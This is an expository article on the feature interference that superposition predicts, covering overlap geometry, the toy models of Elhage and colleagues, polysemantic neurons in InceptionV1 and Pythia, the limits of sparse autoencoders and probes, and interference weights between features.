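# Tests of the feature interference that superposition predicts in trained neural networks

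## What superposition predicts that can be observed

A neural network turns its input into a series of vectors, at least one per layer, and computes its output from them. Superposition is the hypothesis that such a vector represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions. It would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons are a standing difficulty for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal activity.

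Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data and found that they represented more properties than they had dimensions. Researchers can't count the properties in a large network trained on text or images, because nobody has a list of them. They can instead look for the consequences of superposition. The main one is an error in which reading one property from the vector also picks up some of the others, because they share space in it.

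Evidence of this kind can bear on whether directions in the network overlap, whether the overlap causes errors, and whether superposition explains those errors better than anything else does. Each of these can be true without the next. A later layer can filter out the effects of overlapping directions, and overlap can cause errors even in a layer with more than enough dimensions to keep its features separate.

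### Features, directions and overlap

A feature is a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as the text being in French. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human could understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They worked with the third. The number of features a network has depends on the definition.

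The usual assumption is that each feature has a direction in activation space, and that the network records the feature by adding a multiple of that direction to its activation vector. Take a layer with m dimensions and d features. Write fᵢ for the value of feature i on some input (zero when the feature is absent) and wᵢ for its direction. The activation vector is then

h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ + ξ

where ξ stands for whatever the features leave out. Only this last step is linear; deciding whether a text is French takes plenty of nonlinear computation beforehand. The assumption does not hold everywhere either. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and the evidence, cite work on language models in which some quantities lie along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions.

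Overlap is the cosine of the angle between two feature directions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, so if the number of features, d, is larger than m, some directions must overlap. There are good reasons to think that d is larger. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, points to language models with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and internal vectors of 768 dimensions. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, argue that GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons, of which there are roughly five million. These arguments suggest that a network would need more features than it has dimensions or neurons, but they don't show how it represents them.

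Geometry sets a minimum on the total overlap. For d directions of unit length in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, added up over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, come to at least d(d − m)/m. The proof uses the Gram matrix, a d-by-d table of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to d. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions, so the sum of their squares is smallest when m of them equal d/m, which gives d²/m. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, so subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves at least d(d − m)/m. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane meet the bound exactly, since each of the six ordered pairs has a squared overlap of 1/4, and both the total and 3(3 − 2)/2 are 1.5.

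Averaged over all pairs of features, the bound gives a squared overlap close to 1/m when d is much larger than m. In 1,024 dimensions, the typical overlap is therefore 1/32, or about 0.03, and it hardly changes between a hundred thousand features and ten million. One overlap of this size is easy to ignore, but many of them can add up to a problem.

### What a readout picks up

Suppose a later part of the network reads feature i by taking the dot product of the activation with some reading direction vᵢ. The result has three parts:

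vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ

The sum runs over every feature j other than i. The first term is the signal and the last is the residual. The middle term is interference, also called crosstalk, and it is nonzero only when another feature is active on this input and its direction overlaps with the reading direction. The theory therefore predicts that the size and sign of the errors on a given input should follow from which other features are active and how those features overlap with the one being read.

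A feature can be read along a direction other than its own, which matters for any test that starts from measured overlaps. Shi and colleagues work out the lowest error a linear readout can achieve when features vary independently and by equal amounts. For five features whose directions form a regular pentagon, reading each along its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5, in units of a feature's variance. The best linear readout reduces this to 3. When d features are spread evenly in m dimensions, as here, the first error is d/m times the second. No linear readout of such features can reduce the error below d − m.

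A worked example gives a sense of scale. Draw feature directions at random in 1,024 dimensions, read each feature along its own direction, and let k features be active, each with the value 1. For an inactive feature the correct reading is 0. What comes out is the sum of its overlaps with the k active features. Each overlap has mean zero and variance 1/1,024, so the sum has a standard deviation of about √(k/m):

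- With 64 active features, the standard deviation is √(64/1,024), or 0.25.
- With 16 active features, it is 0.125.

If a feature counts as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, then with 16 active features the threshold is four standard deviations above zero, and about 0.003% of the inactive features are falsely detected. With 64 active features the threshold is only two standard deviations above zero, and the share rises to about 2.3%. In a layer with 100,000 features, that means about three false detections with 16 active features and about 2,300 with 64, a roughly 700-fold increase for four times as many active features. As the number of active features grows, false detections should therefore stay rare over a long range and then rise steeply, even though the noise grows only as the square root of that number.

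The numbers in this example are what to expect from a layer with no special arrangement of features. The example assumes that feature directions are random, regardless of which features occur together, that all active features have the same strength, and that the residual is zero. It also uses a bell curve, an approximation that works best when many small overlaps contribute. A trained network can have less interference than this if it keeps apart the features that tend to occur together, or more if it crowds many features into a small part of the space.

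### Why training would produce overlap at all

Elhage and colleagues know the true features in their toy models because they made them. Each input is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise falls between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions with a matrix W, expands it again with the transpose of W, adds a bias b, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Training reduces the difference between this output and the original list, giving more weight to errors on important features.

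Without the ReLU, the network gives perpendicular directions to the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if features are active most of the time, but it represents more than m features when they are sparse. In a network with five features and two dimensions, for example, four features are represented as two pairs of opposite directions at 80% sparsity, and all five form a pentagon at 90%. The switch from one arrangement to another is abrupt, and *Toy Models of Superposition* compares it to a phase change in physics.

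Their analysis of the loss shows why. Representing one more feature lowers the loss, but each overlap between its direction and another feature's raises it. In the linear network, each pair of features adds a penalty proportional to (wⱼ·wᵢ)², and these penalties always outweigh the benefit once all the dimensions are in use. In the ReLU network, on an input where only feature i is active with the value 1, the penalty becomes ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)². This is zero if the overlap is negative or if a negative bias pushes the sum below zero. As features become sparser, inputs with a single active feature account for most of the penalty, so superposition adds little to the loss.

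This shows that training can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and the polygons in particular may occur only in their set-up.

### How a ReLU filters interference

Three feature directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane illustrate both how a ReLU filters interference and the limits of that filtering. Each pair of directions has an overlap of −1/2. The table gives the readings along each direction before and after a ReLU with no bias.

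| Feature values | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, whatever its strength. When two are equally active, the network recovers the right pair but at half strength. If one of the two is less than half as strong as the other, it disappears from the output. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same zero vector that an empty input produces, so no decoder can recover the features.

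Interference from positive overlaps passes through a plain ReLU, so removing it takes a negative bias. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have an overlap of about 0.31, so an active feature with the value 1 gives both its neighbours a reading of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes those false readings, but it also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69 and removes any true feature weaker than 0.31. In the toy models, longer feature vectors compensate for this and can bring a feature of value 1 back to full strength, but weaker features still come out too low. With the length and bias that reproduce a value of 1 correctly, a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

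In the random example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 with 64 features active also involves a trade-off. It lowers the share of false detections from 2.3% to about 0.1%, but raises the share of truly active features that go undetected from about 2% to about 16%. A network that filters interference should therefore produce fewer false responses, and its weak signals should come out too weak or not at all.

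Filtering also complicates every test of superposition, because when it works, two directions can overlap without causing errors in the network's output on ordinary inputs. The overlap is easier to detect with unusual inputs. Elhage and colleagues built small perturbations, at most a tenth of the average input in length, that affect many overlapping directions at once. As superposition formed, the toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to these perturbations. In a network with many layers, errors that get past one filter can also add up in the next layer.

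Everything above concerns storage, where a layer holds features that the network has already computed. Computation in superposition means computing new features with fewer neurons than features. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is possible at small scale, with a toy network that used 40 neurons to approximate the absolute values of 100 sparse features. Gurnee and colleagues expect much more interference in computation than in storage, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of features, so a dot product no longer measures how much one feature disturbs another. The readout equation is therefore at best a first approximation for layers that compute in superposition.

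### Two kinds of interference

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features A and B. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, and the network has to identify which. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network has to detect both without confusing the pair with something else, such as a double-strength A.

Suppose the directions for features A and B have an overlap of 0.3, and we take a reading along A's direction. The reading is 0 when neither feature is present, 0.3 when only B is, 1 when only A is, and 1.3 when both are. Alternating interference occurs when the 0.3 from B alone is mistaken for a weak A. A threshold between 0.3 and 1 prevents this if features are either fully on or fully off, but if they vary in strength, a weak A and a strong B can give the same reading. Simultaneous interference is the difference between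 1 and 1.3. To remove it, the network would have to map both readings to the same value while keeping them distinct from lower readings, which is hard to do with the nonlinear functions that networks commonly use.

Alternating and simultaneous interference depend differently on how often features occur. If features A and B are each active with probability p, independently of each other, exactly one is active (alternating interference) with probability 2p(1 − p), which is roughly proportional to p when p is small. Both are active (simultaneous interference) with probability p². These probabilities are 18% and 1% when p is 10%, and about 2% and 0.01% when p is 1%. The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p. As features get rarer, the benefit and alternating interference therefore shrink together, while simultaneous interference shrinks much faster. Gurnee and colleagues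 conclude that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network uses superposition.

A weak result from a linear method does not show that a feature is missing. For example, a network can store two features on one line, pointing in opposite directions. The value on the line is the first feature minus the second, and a pair of ReLUs recovers both unless both are active. Shi and colleagues calculate that when each feature is active 1% of the time, this decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the features are.

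The p² rule applies to a single pair of features. In a layer with many thousands of features, some are always active, and the summed interference from all k active features matters more than any one pair being active together. Which rule fits a real network better depends on its geometry. The pairwise rule is the better guide when features fall into small groups that overlap within the group and hardly at all outside it, as they tend to in the toy models. The √(k/m) rule is the better guide in a layer where feature directions are nearly random.

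Both rules imply that training should let features overlap if they never occur together, since they avoid the interference that arises when both are active, and should keep apart features that often co-occur. In toy models with two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features took perpendicular directions if they always appeared together and opposite directions if they never did. Correlated features sometimes overlap anyway, because the overlap can help the network reconstruct them.

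### Stand-ins for the true features

Everything so far assumes that the features are known, but in a trained network they have to be estimated. Elhage and colleagues give this lack of ground truth as the reason superposition is hard to study outside toy models. Experimenters repeatedly use three kinds of estimate.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained on the activations of the network being studied. It maps each activation vector to a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. Each number in the list is called a latent and has its own direction in the dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding, which describes data using a few components out of many. SAEs are attractive because they need no labels,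 but a latent is only a candidate for a feature. As Nanda notes, when there are more directions than dimensions, the same vector has infinitely many decompositions, and only sparsity determines which one the SAE uses. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs that split one feature over several latents, and others whose directions barely moved from their random starting points but that scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. The standard SAE also computes its latents with a linear map followed by a ReLU, so they are subject to interference too.

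A contrastive direction is the average activation over inputs that have some property minus the average over inputs that lack it. For single words, it can be as simple as the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman". Under superposition, an activation is a sum of feature directions, so the difference contains the direction of the intended feature and also the direction of every other feature that is more common in one set than in the other. If the French texts in a sample mention Paris more often than the English ones do, the "French" direction includes Paris. Two contrastive directions can therefore have a high cosine because their example sets share a confound, even if the intended features don't overlap.

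A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that an experimenter trains to predict a labelled property from the activations. Its weights form a reading direction, a v rather than a w in the notation above. Training tilts this direction away from features that would interfere with the prediction, so the cosine between two probes can differ from the overlap between the two features. The labels can also fail to isolate the intended property. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, a probe for politicians trained only on names cannot separate "is a politician" from "is about politics". A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, and Barez and colleagues urge care in inferring that it does.

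Errors in these stand-ins can look like interference. A latent that mixes two features will respond to both, and ablating it (removing it from the computation) will damage both, whether or not their true directions overlap. The same ambiguity affects the weights between layers. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread distinguish "interference weights", which connect two features only because their directions overlap, from "real weights", which perform useful computation. Telling them apart requires reliable estimates of the feature directions.

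The table lists where to look for superposition in trained networks. The last column lists possible explanations other than superposition for each observation.

| Where to look | What should appear if superposition holds | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with several meanings | The unrelated features that share a neuron rarely occur on the same input | Perpendicular features rotated away from the neuron axes; accidents of initialisation that training preserves even when there is room for every feature |
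| Weights between features | Many small effective weights between unrelated features, with sizes that follow from the overlaps | Real connections whose purpose nobody has understood; dictionary directions that mix features |
| Token vectors at a language model's output | More vectors than dimensions, with a mean squared overlap near 1/m and a loss that falls as the model gets wider | Similar vectors for tokens with similar meanings; other causes of the improvement with size |
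| Tasks that combine two concepts | More failures for pairs of concepts whose directions overlap more, even when each concept works alone | Pairs that are rare in the training data or confusable in meaning |
| Images with many objects | Errors that rise with the number of objects, above all when their representations overlap | Clutter, small or hidden objects, too few crowded images in training |
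| Steering (adding a direction to the activations) and ablation | Side effects on unrelated features, in proportion to their overlap with the edited direction | A direction that contains several concepts; real causal links between features; edits large enough to push activations outside their normal range |
| Adversarial perturbations | Effective attacks that push along directions overlapping with the target, and weaker attacks when there is room for every feature | Fragile but predictive patterns in the data; a general loss of accuracy in narrow networks |
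| Small perturbations of activations | Activation plateaus, regions around real activations in which small changes hardly affect later layers | Normalisation or saturation that would dampen any small change |
| Reconstruction error of SAEs | Error that grows with the number of active features and lies along overlapping directions | A dictionary that is too small or badly trained; features that are not single directions |

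## Neurons that respond to features which rarely occur together

If a network has to put several features on one neuron, combining features that never occur on the same input causes the least interference. Gurnee and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which each of 100 neurons in a language model responds both to some feature of Python code and to some feature of romance novels. Almost no text is both, and earlier layers may already have computed which kind of text the input is. Later layers can then treat a neuron's response in a program as a sign of its Python feature. Simultaneous interference would occur only in a romance novel that contains code.

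Superposition predicts that unrelated features on the same neuron occur together less often than chance. Most pairs of specific features rarely occur together whatever the network does, so rarity alone doesn't support the prediction. An experimenter has to show that pairs on a shared neuron occur together less often than pairs that don't share one but whose features are equally common.

### Cats and cars in an image classifier

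The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues report in *Zoom In* (2020) that this neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rule out a subtle visual pattern common to all three by using feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step to increase a neuron's response. The resulting images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of such neurons back to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, and adds that neuroscientists usually call the equivalent in brains "mixed selectivity".

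In one layer of InceptionV1, a single neuron detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The next layer has no such neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't come from an inability to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. They added that a later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

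They did not measure how often cars and dogs appear together in the training images. Most ImageNet photographs centre on one object, so nearly any two categories would rarely appear together, including pairs that share no neuron.

The cat neuron also shows why the prediction must be limited to unrelated features. Cat faces and cat legs often appear together, and a neuron that responds to both may simply represent cats. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron "faceted" if it responds to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. They admit that the boundary is subjective, which is a problem for any count of polysemantic neurons.

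### Word pairs in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia language models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method, sparse probing, trains a linear probe to predict a feature from at most k neurons. With k = 1, it finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature. They probed neurons in the transformer's MLP layers, which apply a nonlinear function to each token separately.

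Gurnee and colleagues' main case was compound words. Pythia receives "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase means something quite different from its parts, so some layer has to recognise the combination. There are far more such combinations than neurons. For each of 21 compound words, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. The comparison passages rule out neurons that respond to "security" in any context.

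Many single neurons passed the test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant". When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for the passages that activated this neuron most, 16 of the top 20 contained the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 passages would have wrongly concluded that the neuron responds to one obscure feature.

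A single neuron of this kind can't reliably signal "social security", but several together can. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that respond to the phrase and mostly don't respond to its two words in other combinations. Each also responds to other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

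To see why adding helps, suppose that each neuron responds fully to "social security" and to a random 1% of all other word pairs, independently of the other two. Then only about one other pair in a million activates all three. This method relies on only one word pair being present at a time. If two could be present at once, one that activates the first two neurons and another that activates the third would together look like "social security".

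The weights gave some indirect support for superposition. To respond to two words only in combination, a neuron needs a threshold that neither word can cross alone. For inputs x and y that are either 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) does this, and larger weights with a more negative bias widen the gap between a full match and a partial one. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias, and found that the early layers differed from the later ones as their idealised model predicted. They concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. But a neuron dedicated to a single word pair would also need a negative bias, so these weights are better evidence that neurons have sharp thresholds than that features share neurons.

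### From shared neurons to superposition

Gurnee and colleagues base their argument for superposition on two claims. The first is that the network has more features to represent than neurons. The second is that the neuron axes matter, so training would tend to give each feature its own neuron if there were enough neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the second claim by mixing a layer's activations with random matrices. They compared the 50 most predictive neurons with the 50 most predictive dimensions of each mixture, averaging over five mixtures. The neurons predicted the compound words better. If feature directions had no relation to the neuron axes, the random mixtures should have done about as well. They think the comparison understates the difference, because the task was easy and the surrounding text may have given the random dimensions extra clues.

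For the first claim, they rely on persuasive arguments, like the one about people and neurons in GPT-3, rather than a count of the features in a layer. By their own definitions, studying one neuron can be enough to show polysemanticity, but showing superposition conclusively requires identifying more features than neurons. They studied 21 compound words and a little over 100 features in all, while a single layer of the one-billion-parameter model has 8,192 neurons. Their result shows how a network could represent many word pairs with few neurons, but not that this network had more features than neurons.

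A feature that takes several neurons to detect may also be a composite. Suppose one neuron detects footballers, another baseball players and a third hockey players. No single neuron would identify athletes, but the three together would. Checking whether the neurons activate together can reveal this case, since only one of the three responds to a given athlete. That check can't distinguish superposition from a composite such as "living female footballer", where separate neurons for "living", "female" and "football" all respond at once, just as the three "social security" neurons do. Superposition is the better explanation for "social security" because the other inputs to its neurons seem unrelated to the phrase.

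The compound words cannot test the prediction about co-occurrence. Exactly one word pair ends at any given token, so two different pairs never occur together, whether or not they share a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues chose these features partly for that reason. They found shared neurons where sharing should cause little interference, but a test would also need features that often occur together, for which sharing should cause more.

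Gurnee and colleagues also studied context features, such as "this text is French". This feature constantly occurs together with others, because every token of a French text is also a particular word in a particular construction. They expected context features to have dedicated neurons, and found neurons that respond almost exclusively to French, to code in the programming language Go, or to patent documents. When they set the French neuron to zero on every token, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000. The loss on text in other languages barely changed.

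If the French neuron had also represented some other common feature, ablating it should have raised the loss on other text. This test is much weaker in the large model, because ablating the neuron there hardly changed the loss even on French. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot rule out, in either model, a second feature so rare that its effect on the average loss is too small to notice.

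Compound words share neurons and French apparently has its own neuron, as the theory predicts. But French is also more common than any compound word, probably matters more to the loss, and takes many small pieces of evidence to detect. Any of these differences could explain why it has its own neuron, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the role of co-occurrence.

### Shared neurons without superposition

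Neurons can respond to several features even when no feature directions overlap. For example, suppose two features each have their own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so a linear readout recovers both features exactly, even when they are active together. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that superposition should be defined in terms of feature directions, since rotation changes the neurons' responses but not the overlap between directions.

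Rotated features can be active together without harming a linear readout, so rotation does not predict that they will rarely co-occur. Co-occurrence therefore helps distinguish rotation from superposition. The random-mixture experiment also counts against an arbitrary rotation in Pythia's MLP neurons, but it has no bearing on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. No nonlinear function singles out the residual stream's axes, so Gurnee and colleagues expect its individual dimensions to be polysemantic with or without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, adds nonlinearly represented features to the list of alternatives.

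Initialisation can also cause features to share a neuron. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) use theory and experiments to show that this can happen even when there are ample neurons for every feature, which they call incidental polysemanticity. A network starts training with random weights, and by chance the same neuron may be the best starting point for two features. Training then strengthens both connections. The causes they identify include regularisation, which penalises some solutions during training, and noise in the neurons.

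Such collisions are common even when a layer has many more neurons than features. If each of 100 features starts on a randomly chosen neuron out of 1,000, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will collide on average. It takes about 5,000 neurons to reduce that number to one.

Incidental polysemanticity is harder to distinguish from superposition than rotation is. Training is more likely to separate features that share a neuron if they often occur together, so the features that still share one after training would mostly be those that rarely do. Superposition predicts the same pattern. *Signal in the Noise*, by Gong, Lai and colleagues, reports that polysemantic features in language models carry over to other architectures and training regimes, which is evidence against chance as the whole explanation. The paper's interventions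 on polysemantic neurons are relevant to steering.

Some neurons may appear polysemantic only because one word can have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines MLP neurons that seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs merely share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" would seem to represent both finance and rivers. Two senses of a word rarely apply to the same token, so such a neuron would also seem to respond to features that rarely occur together, as superposition predicts. This can't explain the Pythia neuron that responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven", which have no word in common.

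### Correlated features that help each other

Interference can be useful when two features usually occur together, because one is then evidence for the other. The prediction so far leaves this out, since it treats interference as an error. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can use this kind of interference, and that features that occur together then overlap.

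In the simplest case, two words that always appear together share one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. When both are present, the reading for each word gets 1/2 from its own signal and 1/2 from interference, which add up to the correct value of 1. If only one word appears, both readings are 1/2, so the arrangement works only while the correlation holds.

Prieto and colleagues derive the general version for a linear autoencoder, which is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues without its ReLU. If all the variation in the data fits into the m available dimensions, the interference on feature i is exactly (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the feature's direction. The feature's own signal is ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ, so the two sum to fᵢ. This solution also has smaller weights. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires directions of about unit length, so their squared lengths sum to roughly d,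 the number of features, compared with m in the linear solution. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, therefore favours constructive interference, especially when m is much smaller than d.

To see whether this happens with realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out words such as prepositions, and listed which of them appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the ReLU autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* to compress and reconstruct these lists, using about 1.6 million of them. Each feature is a word, so the features are known exactly, and their correlations come from real text.

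The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. "Christmas" lay near "December", and when both words were present, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas". No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a purely linear decoder recovered the months with an average R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The benefit of related words was clearer for "Beatles". The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only word in the input, but the word's R² on real passages was above 0.5. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false response.

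Filtering was still needed alongside constructive interference. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover 522 of the most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder, with an R² of 0.5 as the threshold for recovery. The same data can also produce different arrangements of features depending on the model's width. With twelve artificial features whose correlations followed a circle, the ReLU autoencoder reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it instead arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which avoids interference between features that occur together.

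This weakens the simple prediction more than the rival causes of polysemanticity do. If correlated features overlap in some parts of a network but not in others, the average relation between co-occurrence and overlap could be positive, negative or close to zero. It would be better to keep the sign of the overlap than to average squared overlaps. Constructive interference requires positive overlaps between features that occur together, while features that point in opposite directions, whose interference a ReLU can filter out, have negative overlaps, and squaring would hide this difference.

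It is uncertain how far the result extends to language models. Prieto and colleagues point out that language models also have semantic clusters and circles of months, but their autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, whereas a language model has to predict the next token. The autoencoder's compressed layer also has no nonlinearity of its own, so the experiment provides evidence about overlapping directions, not specifically about neurons that respond to several features.

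Another experiment in the same paper shows that directions can be similar without any correlation or shortage of space. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to judge the relative position of two cities, such as whether one lies north-west of the other, and each pair of cities appeared only once. Linear probes predicted the coordinates of unseen cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the part of the representation that held the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing that part lowered it to 22%. Neighbouring cities have similar vectors because their coordinates are similar, and anyone who treated each city as a separate feature would mistake this similarity for superposition.

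### What a direct test would need

None of these studies tests whether features that share a neuron occur together more or less often than expected by chance. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measures sharing by selecting the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that respond most to each of two classes of IMDB film reviews. More than 60% of the neurons selected for one class are also selected for the other. Two random selections of that size would have about 30% in common, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. But neurons that respond to film reviews in general, or to almost any text, would appear in both selections. The measurement therefore doesn't establish that the shared neurons represent unrelated features, and it doesn't cover how often those features occur together.

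Using SAE latents in place of known features would create a new problem. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an SAE tends to produce polysemantic latents for features that are often active together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent features that are each active on half of all inputs are both active on a quarter of them. If the SAE's latents mix such features, an experimenter can't cleanly measure how often the features co-occur or whether they share a neuron.

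Limited data is another obstacle. If two independent features are each active on one token in 100,000, 300 million tokens should contain about 0.03 tokens on which both are active, so finding none doesn't show whether the features occur together less often than chance. For features active on one token in 1,000, the expected number is 300, and a shortfall would be easy to see. A test would have to use fairly common features or pool a very large number of rare pairs.

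The possible causes of a shared neuron lead to different expectations for such a test:

| Cause of the shared neuron | Expected co-occurrence of its features |
|---|---|
| Superposition in which later steps filter the interference | Below chance |
| Superposition with constructive interference | Above chance |
| Perpendicular features rotated away from the neuron axes | About chance |
| Collisions at initialisation | About chance at first, then below chance if training separates the pairs that interfere |
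| Different senses of the same word | Below chance |

A result below chance would therefore count against rotation but would not rule out three other explanations. Excluding features that share a word form would eliminate one of them. An experimenter could distinguish superposition from accidents of initialisation by training the same network at several widths. Sharing caused by a shortage of neurons should largely disappear once there are enough for every feature to have its own. Accidental sharing should fall only in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, and should involve different features each time training starts from new random weights.

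## Unwanted weights between features

Features that share the dimensions of a layer also share the weights that read from it and write to it. To see which features a layer connects, a researcher can rewrite its weight matrix W as a table with one entry, called a virtual weight, for each pair of features. If feature j has the direction uⱼ before the layer, and the network reads feature i along vᵢ after it, the virtual weight from j to i is

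Uᵢⱼ = vᵢ·Wuⱼ

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Chris Olah works out what superposition does to this table. He starts from the ideal weights, which the network would use if every feature had a dimension to itself. Write W*ₖₗ for the ideal weight from feature l to feature k. Each ideal weight contributes a piece to W that reads along uₗ and writes along vₖ. For directions of unit length, the virtual weight is then

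Uᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ W*ₖₗ (vᵢ·vₖ)(uₗ·uⱼ)

One term in the sum is the ideal weight from j to i. Every other term comes from a connection between some other pair of features, scaled by the overlaps at its two ends. Suppose the network needs only one connection, with a weight of 1 from feature A to feature B. If feature D has an overlap of 0.3 with A, and feature C has an overlap of 0.3 with B, the table will also contain interference weights of 0.3 from A to C, 0.3 from D to B, and 0.09 from D to C. Knowing the exact direction of every feature would not remove these weights, since the calculation already assumes exact directions.

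### A latent's weights to the vocabulary

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, came across what may be interference weights in a one-layer language model. The model has 512 MLP neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They trained SAEs on the MLP activations and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents.

To find out which tokens a latent makes more likely, they followed its direction through the rest of the network. The MLP's output weights map the direction into the residual stream, a normalisation step (which they approximated) rescales it, and the unembedding matrix takes its dot product with each token's vector. This gives the latent one weight per token. An active latent changes each token's logit, the score from which the model computes the token's probability, in proportion to that weight.

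A latent that should raise only the scores of Arabic tokens also raises or lowers the scores of many unrelated tokens, because the vector it writes lies in the same 128 dimensions as the token vectors.

The weights of the Arabic latent look as one would expect if this were happening. Most cluster around zero, while a much smaller group of large positive weights is for Arabic characters and tokens that encode parts of them. A Hebrew latent has the same two groups. The groups are harder to separate for a latent that responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The token "fr", for example, occurs in base64 strings but also as an abbreviation for French, so even a useful weight for it may be small.

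Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed, and gave it its own SAE. The latent that best matched the Arabic one responded to nearly the same text (their activations had a correlation of 0.91), but the correlation between their token weights was only 0.23. Arabic tokens had high weights in both models, while the other tokens' weights in one model showed no clear relation to their weights in the other. Bricken and colleagues suggested that these other weights were "weight interference", meaning that the model might do better if they were all zero, but superposition makes that impossible.

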